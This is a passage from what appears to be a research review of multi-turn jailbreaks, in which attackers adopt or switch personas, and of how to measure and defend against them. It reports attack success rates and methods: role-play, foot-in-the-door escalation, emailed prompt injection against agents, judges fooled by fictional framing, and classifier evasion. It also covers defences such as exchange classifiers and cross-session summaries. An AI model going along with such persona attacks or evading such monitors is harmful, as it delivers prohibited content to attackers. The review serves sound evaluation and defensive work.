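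This counts against the simplest version of the argument for coherence, in which trust builds up gradually over many turns. If a role has most of its effect as soon as it is introduced, a second role might too, and an attacker wouldn't lose much by switching. But when the first role has already removed nearly all of the refusal signal, a second can add little. Switching would then be useful mainly to an attacker whose first role had failed, and the researchers didn't report the projections for failures separately.

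### Persistence, order and variety

The August 2026 survey by a different team, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, includes experiments on why multi-turn attacks work. One compared three ways of pursuing the same harmful requests. The direct attacker asked once. The persistent attacker slightly reworded the request after each refusal, up to a fixed number of attempts. The foot-in-the-door attacker began with safe questions on a related topic and gradually moved to more sensitive ones.

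| Model | Direct request | Persistence | Foot-in-the-door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Persistence barely helped. If each attempt on GPT-4o had an independent 12% chance of success, just two attempts would succeed 23% of the time, but the persistent attacker succeeded 18% of the time. On Llama 3, two independent attempts would succeed 56% of the time, but the actual rate was 37%. Either the same requests failed every time, or earlier refusals in the conversation made further refusals more likely. The second explanation would give an attacker a reason to change something after a refusal, such as their identity.

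However, foot-in-the-door, the approach that worked, avoided early refusals by asking for nothing objectionable until late in the conversation. An attacker who can do that has less need to escape from a refusal. The approach also depends on each question following naturally from the last, and a new speaker would interrupt that sequence.

Another experiment tested the order of the questions leading up to a harmful request. The questions were graded by how malicious they were. In one condition they grew steadily more malicious, in another they stayed mild, and in a third they came in random order. Averaged over seven models, the final request succeeded 89% of the time after the rising sequence, 77% after the mild questions and 60% after the random order.

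Order usually matters, but how much varies widely between models. The rising sequence beat the random one on six models and tied with it on Mistral, where both succeeded every time. Two closely related older models account for much of the average gap, since random order cut their success by more than 70 points. Without them, the average gap shrinks from 29 points to 12. The mild questions tied with the rising sequence on the same two models.

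An attacker can vary the speaker's identity and the order of the questions independently. They could change identity at every turn while the questions rose steadily in severity, or keep one identity and ask them in random order. So even if shuffling the severity of the questions disrupts an attack, it does not follow that changing identity would too.

Variety had a more favourable result with ActorAttack, where giving the attacker more framings to choose from raised success on all three models tested, although the gains levelled off. Removing the chains of reasoning that developed each framing lowered success more than reducing the number of framings did. The researchers think that extra framings mainly improve the odds of finding one that works.

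*X-Teaming* reports a similar pattern. Against a version of Llama 3 8B with extra training to resist multi-turn attacks, success rose from 70.7% with 10 attack plans to 97.6% with 40, and 50 plans did no better. Four independent batches of 10 plans, each with a 70.7% chance of success, would reach 99.3%, so repetition alone could account for the rise. *MT-JailBench* (2026) also found that one fixed strategy with random variation can explore as effectively as a list of named strategies. These framings and plans are alternative ways to reach the goal, whereas an attacker who switches identity would have to fit several into one conversation.

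In the last of the survey's comparisons, the researchers ran X-Teaming in three ways, keeping the number of turns and retries the same. Average success over four models was 51% with a fixed strategy, 60% with a strategy that adjusted to the model's replies, and 74% with full planning by cooperating agents. An attacker who picks a new identity after reading a refusal is also adapting, and might do better than a rigid attacker for that reason alone. A fair test of switching would let the attacker with one identity adapt just as freely.

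*PsychJail* (2026) trained an attacking model to choose among persuasion tactics and adjust the pressure as the conversation developed. The model averaged an 87.3% success rate across four target models. This shows that an attack can succeed while changing its approach from turn to turn, though the approach varied in tactics and pressure rather than identity.

### Personas fade, but slowly

A persona may also weaken over time, which would give an attacker a reason to replace it. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) tested this on seven models in dialogues of more than 100 rounds. They assigned each model eight fictional characters in turn, including HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, and also ran it with no persona. The character's description stayed in the system prompt throughout.

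In one kind of dialogue, the user interviewed the character about its life and tastes. In the other, the user brought ordinary tasks that real people had given to chatbots, such as planning a trip or finding a recipe. The researchers cut each dialogue at ten points, from start to end, and asked the model the same test questions at each point. Some questions were unsafe, and others only sounded unsafe, such as how to "kill" a computer program.

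At the start, models with a persona answered more unsafe questions than models without one. As the dialogue went on, they refused more often, and their refusal rate approached that of the model with no persona. They also stayed in character less well, particularly when the user gave them tasks. Phrases typical of the character became rarer, and those typical of an ordinary assistant became more common. By the last round, the number of word patterns that distinguished the two had fallen by 41%.

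Some of the extra refusals were overcautious. Early on, one model playing a witch from a television series answered a harmless request for advice on staging a massacre for a TV show, but after 102 rounds it refused. Such refusals increased in the interviews but not in the task dialogues, so the return to normal was incomplete.

Switching to a fresh persona would restore what the old one had lost, but an attacker could also restore it by repeating the old one, as STAR does at every turn. The dialogues were also longer than a STAR attack, which is over by turn seven. The first measurement after the start came at about round 11, and the full dialogues were longer than 99.99% of the conversations in WildChat. The results therefore can't show whether a persona fades during an attack as short as STAR's, and none of the dialogues contained an attacker trying to maintain the persona.

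Larger models lost less of the persona, though all lost some. The personas were well-known fictional characters, and a professional role closer to the model's normal manner might fade differently.

### Role-play against commercial models

The experiments on STAR and foot-in-the-door mostly used older or smaller models. In the Cisco report *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. They ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks and sorted them into five families by strategy.

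Of the five families of attack, role-play and persona adoption had the highest success rate, at 29.89% of attacks, and gradual escalation had the lowest, at 20.04%. Reframing a request after a refusal, which is close to what a switching attacker does, fell between the two. Conversations contained nearly five attacks on average, so the share of conversations with at least one success could be higher than these rates.

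Gradual escalation far outperformed persistence in the survey's experiments but came last in the Cisco tests. These results don't contradict each other outright, because the Cisco tests had no persistence condition, but they are a reason not to assume that slow, coherent escalation is always the best approach.

Attack success depended far more on the model than on the strategy. Overall success rates ranged from 7.89% on Amazon's Nova 2 Lite to 88.30% on xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning turned off. Within each family, the most and least vulnerable models differed by 80 to 89 percentage points. Turning on reasoning in Grok lowered its rate to 43.47%, a drop more than four times as large as the gap between the best and worst strategies.

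Conley and Chang call their comparison descriptive and make no claim about causes. Their report doesn't give the number of personas in each conversation or separate attacks that kept one persona from attacks that changed it. A high rate for role-play is therefore consistent with either approach working better. The results show that personas remained useful against commercial models in 2026, though newer models have since replaced many of those tested.

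Cisco also has a commercial interest in the results. It concludes that protection has to move outside the model, into guardrails and monitoring, and it sells such protection in a product called AI Defense, which it says the findings are meant to inform. The conclusion may still well be right. The researchers also chose many of the prompts because they were difficult, so the rates don't show how often attacks succeed in ordinary use.

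### Does a consistent speaker earn trust?

Most of this evidence concerns roles that shape the model's answers. An attacker might gain less from changing who the user claims to be. *Aegis* (2026), a study of AI voice agents, gave its attackers five different manners and identities, including an impatient customer, a technical expert and someone pretending to work for the company. Average success rates differed by only a few points between them. If the choice of identity matters so little, switching from a weak identity to a stronger one can't help much, but switching could still help by confusing a detector or escaping a refusal.

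In some settings, though, a recognisable identity helps the attacker. In *ClawSafety* (2026), an attacker emailed instructions to AI agents that handle a user's work. In the standard version, the sender's name matched that of a colleague the agent already knew about. Leaks fell to 19 out of 40 trials when the researchers replaced colleagues' names with job titles throughout the workspace, so that the agent could no longer match the sender to a known person.

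These attacks worked better in longer conversations. The success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 50% after 10 turns of ordinary work to 77.5% after 64, and the rate against GPT-5.1 rose from 75% to 95%. Nearly all of the increase came by turn 40. The researchers think the agent learns the team's habits and relationships and becomes more likely to act on messages from within the team.

An attacker who kept changing names would lose that advantage. But this setting is quite different from a jailbreak by a chat user, because the user is innocent, the attacker is a third party, and the agent can check names against genuine records. A chatbot that has only the user's word has less reason to trust the second message from someone claiming to be a nurse more than the first.

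*Breaking Minds, Breaking Systems* (2025) makes the most explicit argument for continuity. Its attack plans a course of psychological manipulation to fit the target model's personality. A version that used fixed templates instead of a plan succeeded 73% of the time, less often than the full method. The researchers credit the difference to the planner, which sustains a persona context across turns and so keeps the model from returning to its normal caution. But they also say that the templates couldn't adapt to refusals in mid-conversation. The version without planning therefore lacked both continuity and flexibility, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

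### A modest case for coherence

When the obstacle is the model's own refusals, the evidence favours keeping an identity that is already working. Attackers using one role throughout have reached success rates close to the maximum. Useful history improved STAR's results by about 25 points, and tests with shuffled scenes and shuffled questions show that disrupting the conversation usually makes an attack less effective. A direct test could easily show the opposite, though, because all these results come from changing something other than identity.

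The evidence for keeping an identity is even weaker when the model has just refused it. Persisting under the same identity achieved very little, and refusals in the conversation history clearly hurt the attacker. Switching after a refusal might help, though perhaps no more than starting a new session. If a switch did succeed, that would support changing once and then keeping whatever worked, rather than switching constantly.

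A separate detector could change whether switching identities works better than keeping one. Conley and Chang deliberately tested models without content filters, and the other experiments on refusals measured whether the model complied, with no separate guard to evade. If a guard checks one turn at a time and is sensitive to the speaker, a new identity could help the attacker more than the loss of coherence hurts. Switching looks less useful against a monitor that checks the whole session.

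## How should robustness to changing identities be measured?

The most direct way is to run the same attack several times, changing only how the attacker uses identities, and compare the results for each goal. Keeping everything else equal is hard. The query budget, the judge and the quality of the attacker's writing can each change the measured success rate by tens of percentage points, which could easily hide the effect of switching or be mistaken for it.

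### Five versions of one attack

A suitable experiment would have five versions, or arms. Each would have the same harmful goals, number of turns, query budget and judge.

| Arm | What the attacker does | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | Asks without any identity | The baseline |
| Fixed persona | Keeps one identity throughout | Against no persona: the effect of having an identity |
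| Change every turn | Adopts a new identity at each turn | Against the fixed persona: the effect of constant switching |
| Change after refusal | Keeps an identity until the model refuses | Against the fixed persona: the effect of switching to escape a refusal |
| Change of style | Keeps one identity but varies tone and vocabulary | Against a change every turn: whether identity matters beyond wording |

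The last arm is needed because changing the identity also changes the wording, as a nurse and a novelist write differently. If a nurse who is formal in one message and chatty in the next does as well as a series of different people, the attacker benefits from varied wording rather than varied identities.

The fixed-persona arm needs many personas, each used in a separate set of conversations. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) tested five personas on seven models with three attacks, and the effect of a given persona often varied greatly with the model and the attack. A test with one fixed persona would therefore mostly measure how effective that persona is. Drawing the personas for every arm from the same pool, and using each equally often, would avoid this problem.

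That design compares switching with an average persona, but a competent attacker would keep the best one. The experiment could add a best-persona condition, as long as the researchers choose the persona on one set of goals and score it on another. In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) measured how much choosing and scoring on the same data can matter in a different setting, where a program picks which of several models should answer each request. They compared the program with the best single model. Choosing that model from the test results instead of separate data made its rate of harmful replies look 4.5 to 11.3 percentage points lower when the test contained new categories of request.

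The fixed arm should restate its identity at every turn, so that its messages are as long as those in the switching arm and the persona has less chance to fade. Every arm should allow a request to be reworded after a refusal. The refusals should stay in the history, unlike in STAR.

Researchers would also need to check that the model adopted each assigned persona. *Modeling Complex Behaviors* (2026) gave vision-language models one personality and then the opposite one in the same conversation. The models usually adopted the second personality, but more weakly than when it came first. For example, a model told to show low openness scored 1.0 on a five-point questionnaire when that was its only instruction, and 2.3 after a switch. If switching seemed to have no effect on safety, the model may never have fully switched.

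Evaluations should test claimed identities separately from assigned personas, and models with a guard separately from those without one, because switching may work differently in each case.

### How much budgets and judges matter

*MT-JailBench* shows what can go wrong when the conditions differ. The researchers rebuilt five multi-turn attacks from interchangeable parts and tested them on 159 harmful behaviours from HarmBench. They first gave each attack its original settings and up to 50 exchanges with the model. Then they limited all five to ten exchanges, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts. Separately, they counted a success only if three different judges agreed on it. These are the success rates against GPT-4o:

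| Attack | Original settings, own judge | Equal budget, own judge | Original settings, three judges | Equal budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% |
| Foot-in-the-door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |

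Crescendo rose from fourth place to first, and foot-in-the-door fell from third to last. The budget mattered most for attacks that can restart with a different approach, such as ActorBreaker. The judge mattered most for foot-in-the-door and Chain of Attack, which had used lenient judges. Crescendo came first on both Llama models, but X-Teaming beat it on GPT-5 by 25.2% to 18.3%.

Requiring three judges to agree may be somewhat unfair to attacks built around a lenient judge, because these attacks stop as soon as that judge counts a success and have no chance to continue until the others agree. The fairest solution is to use the same judge for all five arms from the start.

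The researchers also replaced parts of Crescendo one at a time. The part that writes the prompts made the most difference, while the rules for revising prompts and for deciding when to retry had moderate effects. So the same model should write the messages in all five arms, with the same instructions except those about identity. Otherwise, an improvement due to better-written messages could be mistaken for the effect of using identities better.

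### Unfamiliar personas and innocent role changes

If a defence was trained on examples of persona attacks, researchers should also test it on kinds of persona that were missing from its training. They should withhold whole categories, such as all medical roles or all fictional villains, rather than individual personas at random, because training on a nurse and a surgeon helps the defence considerably with a pharmacist.

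Bhatti and Vaddina trained a simple program to predict from a request's text whether each of 44 models would respond harmfully. Its AUC was 0.86 when the test requests came from the same categories as the training requests, but 0.65 when they came from categories not in the training data. Similarly, a defence tested only on random held-out personas could look much better than it would against a new type of persona.

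The test also needs harmless conversations in which people change roles for ordinary reasons, such as interview practice, fiction, or a user mentioning a second job. The most useful would closely copy the attacks but have a permitted goal. In the bakery example, the customer, employee and pupil could all ask for a recipe the bakery has already published. A monitor that flags this conversation is reacting to the changes of identity rather than to an attempt to get secret information.

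*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of matched control, called a safe twin, to test AI agents that use tools. Claude Opus 4.6 carried out a prohibited action in 4% of the attack conversations but completed only 74% of the permitted twins. Llama-3.3-70B carried out a prohibited action in 7% of the attacks and completed 98% of the twins. Claude looks slightly better on attack success alone, but many operators would prefer Llama's balance.

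### What to count

The simplest measure is success per attempt, the share of attack conversations that produce the harmful content. Success per goal is the share of goals for which at least one attempt works, so it rises with the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues liken mixing the two measures to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another, a comparison that more data would not make fair.

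Both measures are useful because they can differ. Asif and colleagues repeated their attack scenarios and counted those in which an agent failed at least once. For GPT-4o, the rate was 23% with one run and 42% with five. If every scenario had an independent 23% chance of failure in each run, the five-run rate would be 73%, so the failures were concentrated in some of the scenarios. Switching personas might help an attacker succeed more often on goals that were already easy, or reach new ones, and only the second would raise success per goal much.

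Evaluators also have to define which reply in an attempt counts. *SEMA-Auto* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports one rate based on the final reply alone and another that counts a success at any of the first ten turns. The second suits the five arms better, because a harmful reply at turn three does damage even if the model refuses at turn four.

The number of turns to first failure measures how quickly an attack works. It is undefined for attacks that never succeed, and averaging it over only the successful attacks can mislead. A test condition with two quick successes would appear faster than one with the same two plus twenty slower ones. A better summary is the share of all conversations in which the model has failed by each turn.

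This timing also affects whether the test can detect switching. The fixed arm and the two switching arms are identical at turn one, so if the model complies immediately, the test can't show a difference between them. In *PsychJail*, the attack on Gemma 2 9B succeeded at turn one for 64% of the prompts and by turn three for only another 17%. By contrast, among 16 failures that Asif and colleagues examined, none happened in the first four turns and half took until turn 11. The five-arm test therefore needs goals that the model usually refuses at first, and enough turns afterwards for the arms to diverge.

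The detection rate is the share of attack conversations that the monitor flags. For a successful attack, an alarm should count only if it comes in time to withhold the harmful reply. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that the monitor flags, and researchers should report it separately for ordinary chats and for those with role changes. A monitor could flag 5% of harmless conversations overall but 30% of those with role changes, which are the easiest to confuse with attacks.

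### The gap between fixed and switching attacks

The main result would be the difference in success between switching and keeping one persona. Since both arms use the same goals, the researchers can compare them goal by goal:

$$\hat{\Delta} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\left(\bar{s}_{g,\text{switch}} - \bar{s}_{g,\text{fixed}}\right)$$

Here $G$ is the number of goals and $\bar{s}$ is the share of attempts on a goal that succeeded in each arm. To get a confidence interval, researchers can draw $G$ goals at random with replacement, recalculate the gap, repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the results. *StateFence* (2026), a study of defences for security agents, used 5,000 such resamples and also McNemar's test, which counts only the cases where the two conditions had different outcomes.

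Suppose a switching attack and a fixed-persona attack each try the same 100 goals once. Both succeed on 30 goals, both fail on 45, only switching succeeds on 16, and only the fixed persona succeeds on 9. The success rates are 46% for switching and 39% for the fixed persona, a gap of 7 points with a 95% interval from about −3 to 17. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.23, so this result is quite compatible with switching making no difference. With 400 goals and the same proportions, the interval would narrow to about 2 to 12 points. STAR's main comparison used 50 goals, which would be far too few to detect a gap of this size.

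Testing 200 goals in five arms, with five attempts per goal in each arm, would take a manageable 5,000 conversations per model, fewer than the 6,986 that Conley and Chang ran in total.

### Success and detection are not independent

It is tempting to combine attack success and detection into one number. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, a June paper about a new detector, do this with what they call the evasion attack success rate:

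$$\text{eASR} = \text{ASR} \times (1 - \text{TPR})$$

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the detection rate. The paper describes the result as the probability that an attack both jailbreaks the model and escapes detection, but this holds only if success and detection are independent.

Suppose 100 attacks include 40 successes and the detector flags 70. The formula gives $0.40 \times 0.30 = 12\%$. But the same totals are consistent with very different outcomes:

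| | Successes flagged | Successes missed | Failures flagged | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every success flagged | 40 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Independent | 28 | 12 | 42 | 18 |
| Successes missed as often as possible | 10 | 30 | 60 | 0 |

The true share of attacks that succeed undetected could be anything from 0% to 30%. In general, if $S$ means that the attack succeeds and $D$ that the detector flags it,

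$$\max(0,\ P(S) - P(D)) \ \le\ P(S \text{ and not } D)\ \le\ \min(P(S),\ 1 - P(D))$$

Prompts that get past the guard are probably also more likely to succeed against the model. Blatant requests are easy to flag and likely to be refused, while a plausible professional request may get past both. The PCAP results fit this pattern. Granite Guardian passed 71% of the prompts that worked, but only 14% to 33% of each attacking model's prompts overall. Multiplying the overall pass rate by the attack success rate would therefore have understated undetected successes by a factor of at least two.

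The error is small when a detector catches almost nothing. In one of the paper's tests, an attack designed to evade a detector called HiddenDetect succeeded 81% of the time against Llama 2, and the formula gave 78%. These figures imply a detection rate of about 4%, so the true value must be between 77% and 81%. The problem is worst for detectors that work moderately well, which most need careful comparison.

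The formula could also hide an effect of switching. Two arms might have identical success and detection rates even though the monitor misses 5 successful attacks in one and 25 in the other. Researchers who have both verdicts for every conversation don't need to assume independence, because they can count the successes that went undetected.

### Scripted attacks and attacks that respond

In a static attack, the attacker writes every message before the conversation starts, while in an interactive attack, the attacker writes each message after reading the model's reply. Static attacks take few resources and are easy to repeat, since researchers can send exactly the same messages to every model, but the messages stay the same whether the model refuses, complies or asks a question.

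The arm that changes identity after a refusal has to be interactive, so for a fair comparison all five should be.

BLINDSPOT gives an idea of how much an attacker can gain from reading the replies. A simulated user attacks an agent that has access to tools, such as files and messages. The attack's objective stays fixed, but the user generates each message from the conversation so far:

$$u_t \sim \pi_U(\cdot \mid h_{t-1}, a, q_t)$$

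where $u_t$ is the new message, $\pi_U$ is the simulated user, $h_{t-1}$ is the history, $a$ is the type of attack and $q_t$ is its current stage. If the agent refuses, the user may present the request differently. If the agent asks for authorisation, the user may claim that a manager has already approved the action.

Asif and colleagues compared this user with a version that couldn't see the agent's previous reply. Prohibited actions became more common in all 13 models when the user could respond:

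| Model | Without seeing replies | Responding to replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 22% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 37% | 58% |

The ratios for the strongest models are calculated from very small rates, but the direction is consistent. The responding user could change its framing, urgency and claims of authority at once, so these figures don't isolate the effect of changing identity.

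Bhatti and Vaddina studied a more limited kind of adaptation. In their data, AI agents loaded material containing hidden malicious instructions based on six published templates. A static attacker always used the same template. Based on results from half of the runs, a general attacker picked the template that worked best across five models, and a targeted attacker picked the best one for each model. The researchers scored all three attackers on the remaining runs and also recorded how often the agent flagged the instructions as suspicious.

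| Attacker | Success | Agent flagged the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 70.27% | 6.24% |
| General | 70.18% | 6.31% |
| Targeted | 80.62% | 2.25% |

The targeted attacker's success rate seems to be ten points higher than the static attacker's, but their runs weren't evenly matched. In matched runs, the gain was only 1.3 points (95% interval −3.6 to 8.2). Those runs still showed a 4.0-point drop in flags (95% interval 1.9 to 5.6), which came entirely from GPT-5.4, whose flag rate fell from 24% to 4%. So there is good evidence that the targeted attacker made GPT-5.4 less likely to flag the attack, but not that it made attacks succeed more often.

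The experiment involved no personas, and an attacker choosing among a few ready-made templates is much weaker than one who can write new messages. But the result calls for caution in the five-arm test, because a ten-point gap can mostly disappear once the runs are properly matched.

The same study used its recorded runs to simulate a system that hands unflagged cases to a second model, and found that fewer flags don't always mean more harm. The targeted attack reduced estimated harm by 4.9 to 10.6 points, but only because one of the possible replacement models resisted every template except the one the static attacker used. Without that model, the attack raised estimated harm by 2.3 to 8.9 points. A test of a complete defence should therefore measure the harmful output that reaches the user as well as the detection rate.

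### Judges can react to the persona

An automated judge can create a difference between the arms if the persona affects its verdict. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with human labels on 596 replies. One was a classifier trained to recognise harmful replies, and the other three were small general-purpose models prompted to act as judges.

The classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful replies (its recall), and 83.5% of the replies it flagged were harmful (its precision). The general-purpose models had similar or better precision, from 81% to 94%, but their recall ranged from 6% to 65%.

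Gao then took harmful replies that each judge had correctly identified and added harmless text around them. Presenting the reply as dialogue from a novel reversed 41% to 60% of the general-purpose models' verdicts, and putting a sentence of refusal in front reversed 39% to 88%. Each change reversed under 2% of the classifier's verdicts. Persona attacks often produce replies in the form of fiction, so general-purpose judges may miss harmful ones.

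Suppose an attack has a true success rate of 40% in two arms, but the replies are plain in one and fictional in the other. Ignoring false positives, a judge with 65% recall on plain replies would flag 26% of attempts in the plain arm as successful. If the fictional framing reversed 41% of those correct verdicts, the judge would flag only about 15% in the other arm. The researchers would then measure an 11-point gap between two arms with the same true success rate.

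A frontier model could do much better than Gao's judges, which were small and might have had higher recall with better prompts. But larger models may still be unreliable. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested attacks on judges that grade work such as translations and code, and found that reasoning models had no consistent advantage. Robustness depended heavily on the model and the wording of its instructions.

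Gao recommends multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision. This can go wrong when successful attacks are rarer than in the labelled sample. Gao's figures imply that the classifier flagged about 16% of harmless replies. If only 10% of the replies in an arm were harmful, it would report about 24%, and multiplying by 0.835 would still leave 20%, twice the true rate. A better correction uses both error rates:

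$$p = \frac{\hat{p} - f}{r - f}$$

where $p$ is the true success rate, $\hat{p}$ is the reported one, $r$ is the judge's recall and $f$ is the share of harmless replies that it flags. In this example, the formula recovers the 10%. If $r$ and $f$ are the same in every arm, the judge's errors only shrink the gap between arms, by about a fifth for this classifier. If they differ, the gap can be wrong in either direction.

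*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that LLM judges become less reliable when the attack or the target model changes. Each study should therefore have people label a random sample of replies from every arm, rather than rely on labels from another study.

Scoring the same replies with judges from different developers also helps. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) used four such judges to study how personas affect ordinary work. All four judges' scores showed that personas gave replies more expert depth but also led to more fabrication. For factual correctness, scores from Qwen and Gemini showed a small improvement, while scores from GPT and Claude showed a decline. A gap between the arms that appeared with only one judge would also be suspect.

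### Does the simulated attacker keep its goal?

The five arms would need thousands of conversations, so a model would have to play the attacker. If it drifts from the attack's goal when it changes persona, the switching arm will have fewer successes for a reason unrelated to the target's safety. Feng and colleagues observed similar drift in an untrained attacking model, whose later messages gradually turned into harmless requests.

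Standard checks on simulated users may miss a change in the user's style or goal. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, introduced ten faults into simulations of real people working with AI agents. One fault changed the simulated user's writing style but kept the same goal, and another replaced the goal with a different one. Three existing sets of checks each detected five or six of the ten faults. Two of them detected the new style but missed the new goal, and the third did the reverse.

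In response, the researchers designed their own checks, which detected all ten. But when comparing two conversations, the checks gave the one with the replaced goal a lower score only about two thirds of the time, compared with half by chance. They can reveal a systematic problem in an arm, but they are not accurate enough to decide whether a particular conversation is valid.

Another option is to keep the goal separate from the persona. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) does this to simulate difficult but honest customers. One component tracks which parts of the user's goal remain, another chooses the next move and the tone, and a third writes the message. A judge then checks that the user behaved plausibly and kept pursuing the goal.

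In a set of retail tasks with GPT-5.4 nano as the agent, 90% of these conversations were valid at the first attempt, compared with 86% for an ordinary simulated user. With an emotional simulated user that other researchers had designed by hand, only 46% were valid with this agent, but 94% and 92% were valid with two other agents. Validity can therefore depend on the model under test as well as on the simulated user.

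Sharma and colleagues discarded invalid conversations and tried again, up to 15 times. Doing the same in the five-arm test could bias the comparison. If the switching attacker lost its goal in half of its conversations and the fixed attacker in a tenth, the remaining switching conversations might come mostly from the easier goals. The researchers should report how many conversations they discarded in each arm, and calculate the gap between arms with and without the discarded conversations. If switching helps only when those conversations are excluded, the target may still have a real weakness, but one that this simulated attacker can't reliably exploit.

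## Which defences hold up when the identity keeps changing?

A defence is most likely to work against changing identities if it relies on something the attacker can't change without giving up the goal, such as the content of the reply. Researchers have tested several such defences against attackers who adapt, but apparently not against an identity that changes from turn to turn. The effectiveness of these defences against switching therefore has to be inferred from how they work.

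### Judging the reply in context

Changing the model's identity doesn't remove prohibited content from its reply, so the attacker's best way to get past a classifier that reads replies is to disguise that content. Anthropic's earlier classifiers checked prompts and replies separately, and attackers got past them with replies that looked harmless without the prompt. But such disguises make the answers worse. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a hard science test fell from 74% to 32% with one disguise and to 49% with another.

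*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's replacement, called an exchange classifier. It checks the prompt, then checks the reply in batches as the model writes it, each time together with the conversation that led to it. If the classifier's score gets too high, the system blocks the rest of the reply. The conversation includes any earlier identities, so the classifier at least has the information it needs to connect them.

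Running a large classifier on everything is expensive, so the production version has two stages. First, a probe reads the activations that the protected model has already computed, which costs almost nothing. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, a fine-tuned version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the system combines the two raw scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

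In tests on recorded attacks, a probe and a classifier together stopped more than either did alone, apparently because they make different mistakes.

The probe's training also suits attacks that start innocently. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, even if the harm appears only near the end. Ordinary training would penalise the probe for rating the harmless opening of such an exchange as harmless. The researchers instead weighted the error at each token $t$ by

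$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar{z}_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\bar{z}_{t'}/\tau)}$$

where $\bar{z}_t$ is the probe's average score over the last 16 tokens and $\tau$ controls how unequal the weights are. Tokens with low scores get very little weight, so the probe can rate the opening as safe and change its verdict later.

To test the system, the researchers paid people to look for a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They classed a strategy as high-risk if it got the system to answer more than five of the questions at least half as fully as an unprotected model would.

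| System | Attempts | High-risk strategies found | Share of real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Production version with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up about four high-risk strategies, so finding only one is encouraging but could be partly luck. In an estimated 1,736 hours of trying, nobody found a strategy that got the production version to answer all eight questions in that much detail. Experts outside the paid programme did find such strategies for the version with two classifiers in sequence, using automated tools and considerable effort.

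The attackers could adapt and use any identities they liked, but the researchers don't report how many changed identity during a conversation. The test also covered only weapons of mass destruction, where dangerous detail is fairly easy to define. Fraud would probably be harder for a reply classifier to detect, because the same letter can be a scam or a sample for a training course.

### Following the user across conversations

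The running tallies of evidence described earlier would have to carry over between sessions to catch an attacker who opens a new session for each identity.

ChatGPT now has a limited version of this. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), a model writes short factual notes, called safety summaries, about earlier signs of serious danger. The company keeps them for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. ChatGPT can therefore respond more carefully to a request that looks ordinary by itself because of what the user wrote in an earlier conversation.

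OpenAI reports that safe responses in difficult long conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm, and by 16% for harm to others. For risks spread over several conversations, the improvements on GPT-5.5 Instant were 39% for suicide and self-harm, and 52% for harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The test conversations imitated situations in which danger became clearer over time, and OpenAI doesn't mention users who change identity to hide a goal. The system doesn't yet cover biology or cyber security.

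OpenAI also reviews accounts. According to *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated tools flag suspicious activity, and trained staff then read the surrounding conversation and look for patterns of behaviour over time. If they find a serious violation, the company may ban the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. A reviewer could notice that the same person made the same request as a nurse on Monday and as a detective on Tuesday. But human review takes time, so the attacker may already have the answer. OpenAI gives no detection or error rates for the process.

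### Checking whether the meaning survives

*DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tries to detect disguised requests with three model calls. The first turns the prompt into a structured summary, the second reconstructs the prompt from the summary alone, and the third compares the reconstruction with the original. If a harmful request was scattered through the prompt in fragments, the summary will probably miss some of them. The reconstruction will then lack them too, and the system treats the mismatch as a warning sign. A separate call judges the original prompt directly, and the system blocks the request if either check fails.

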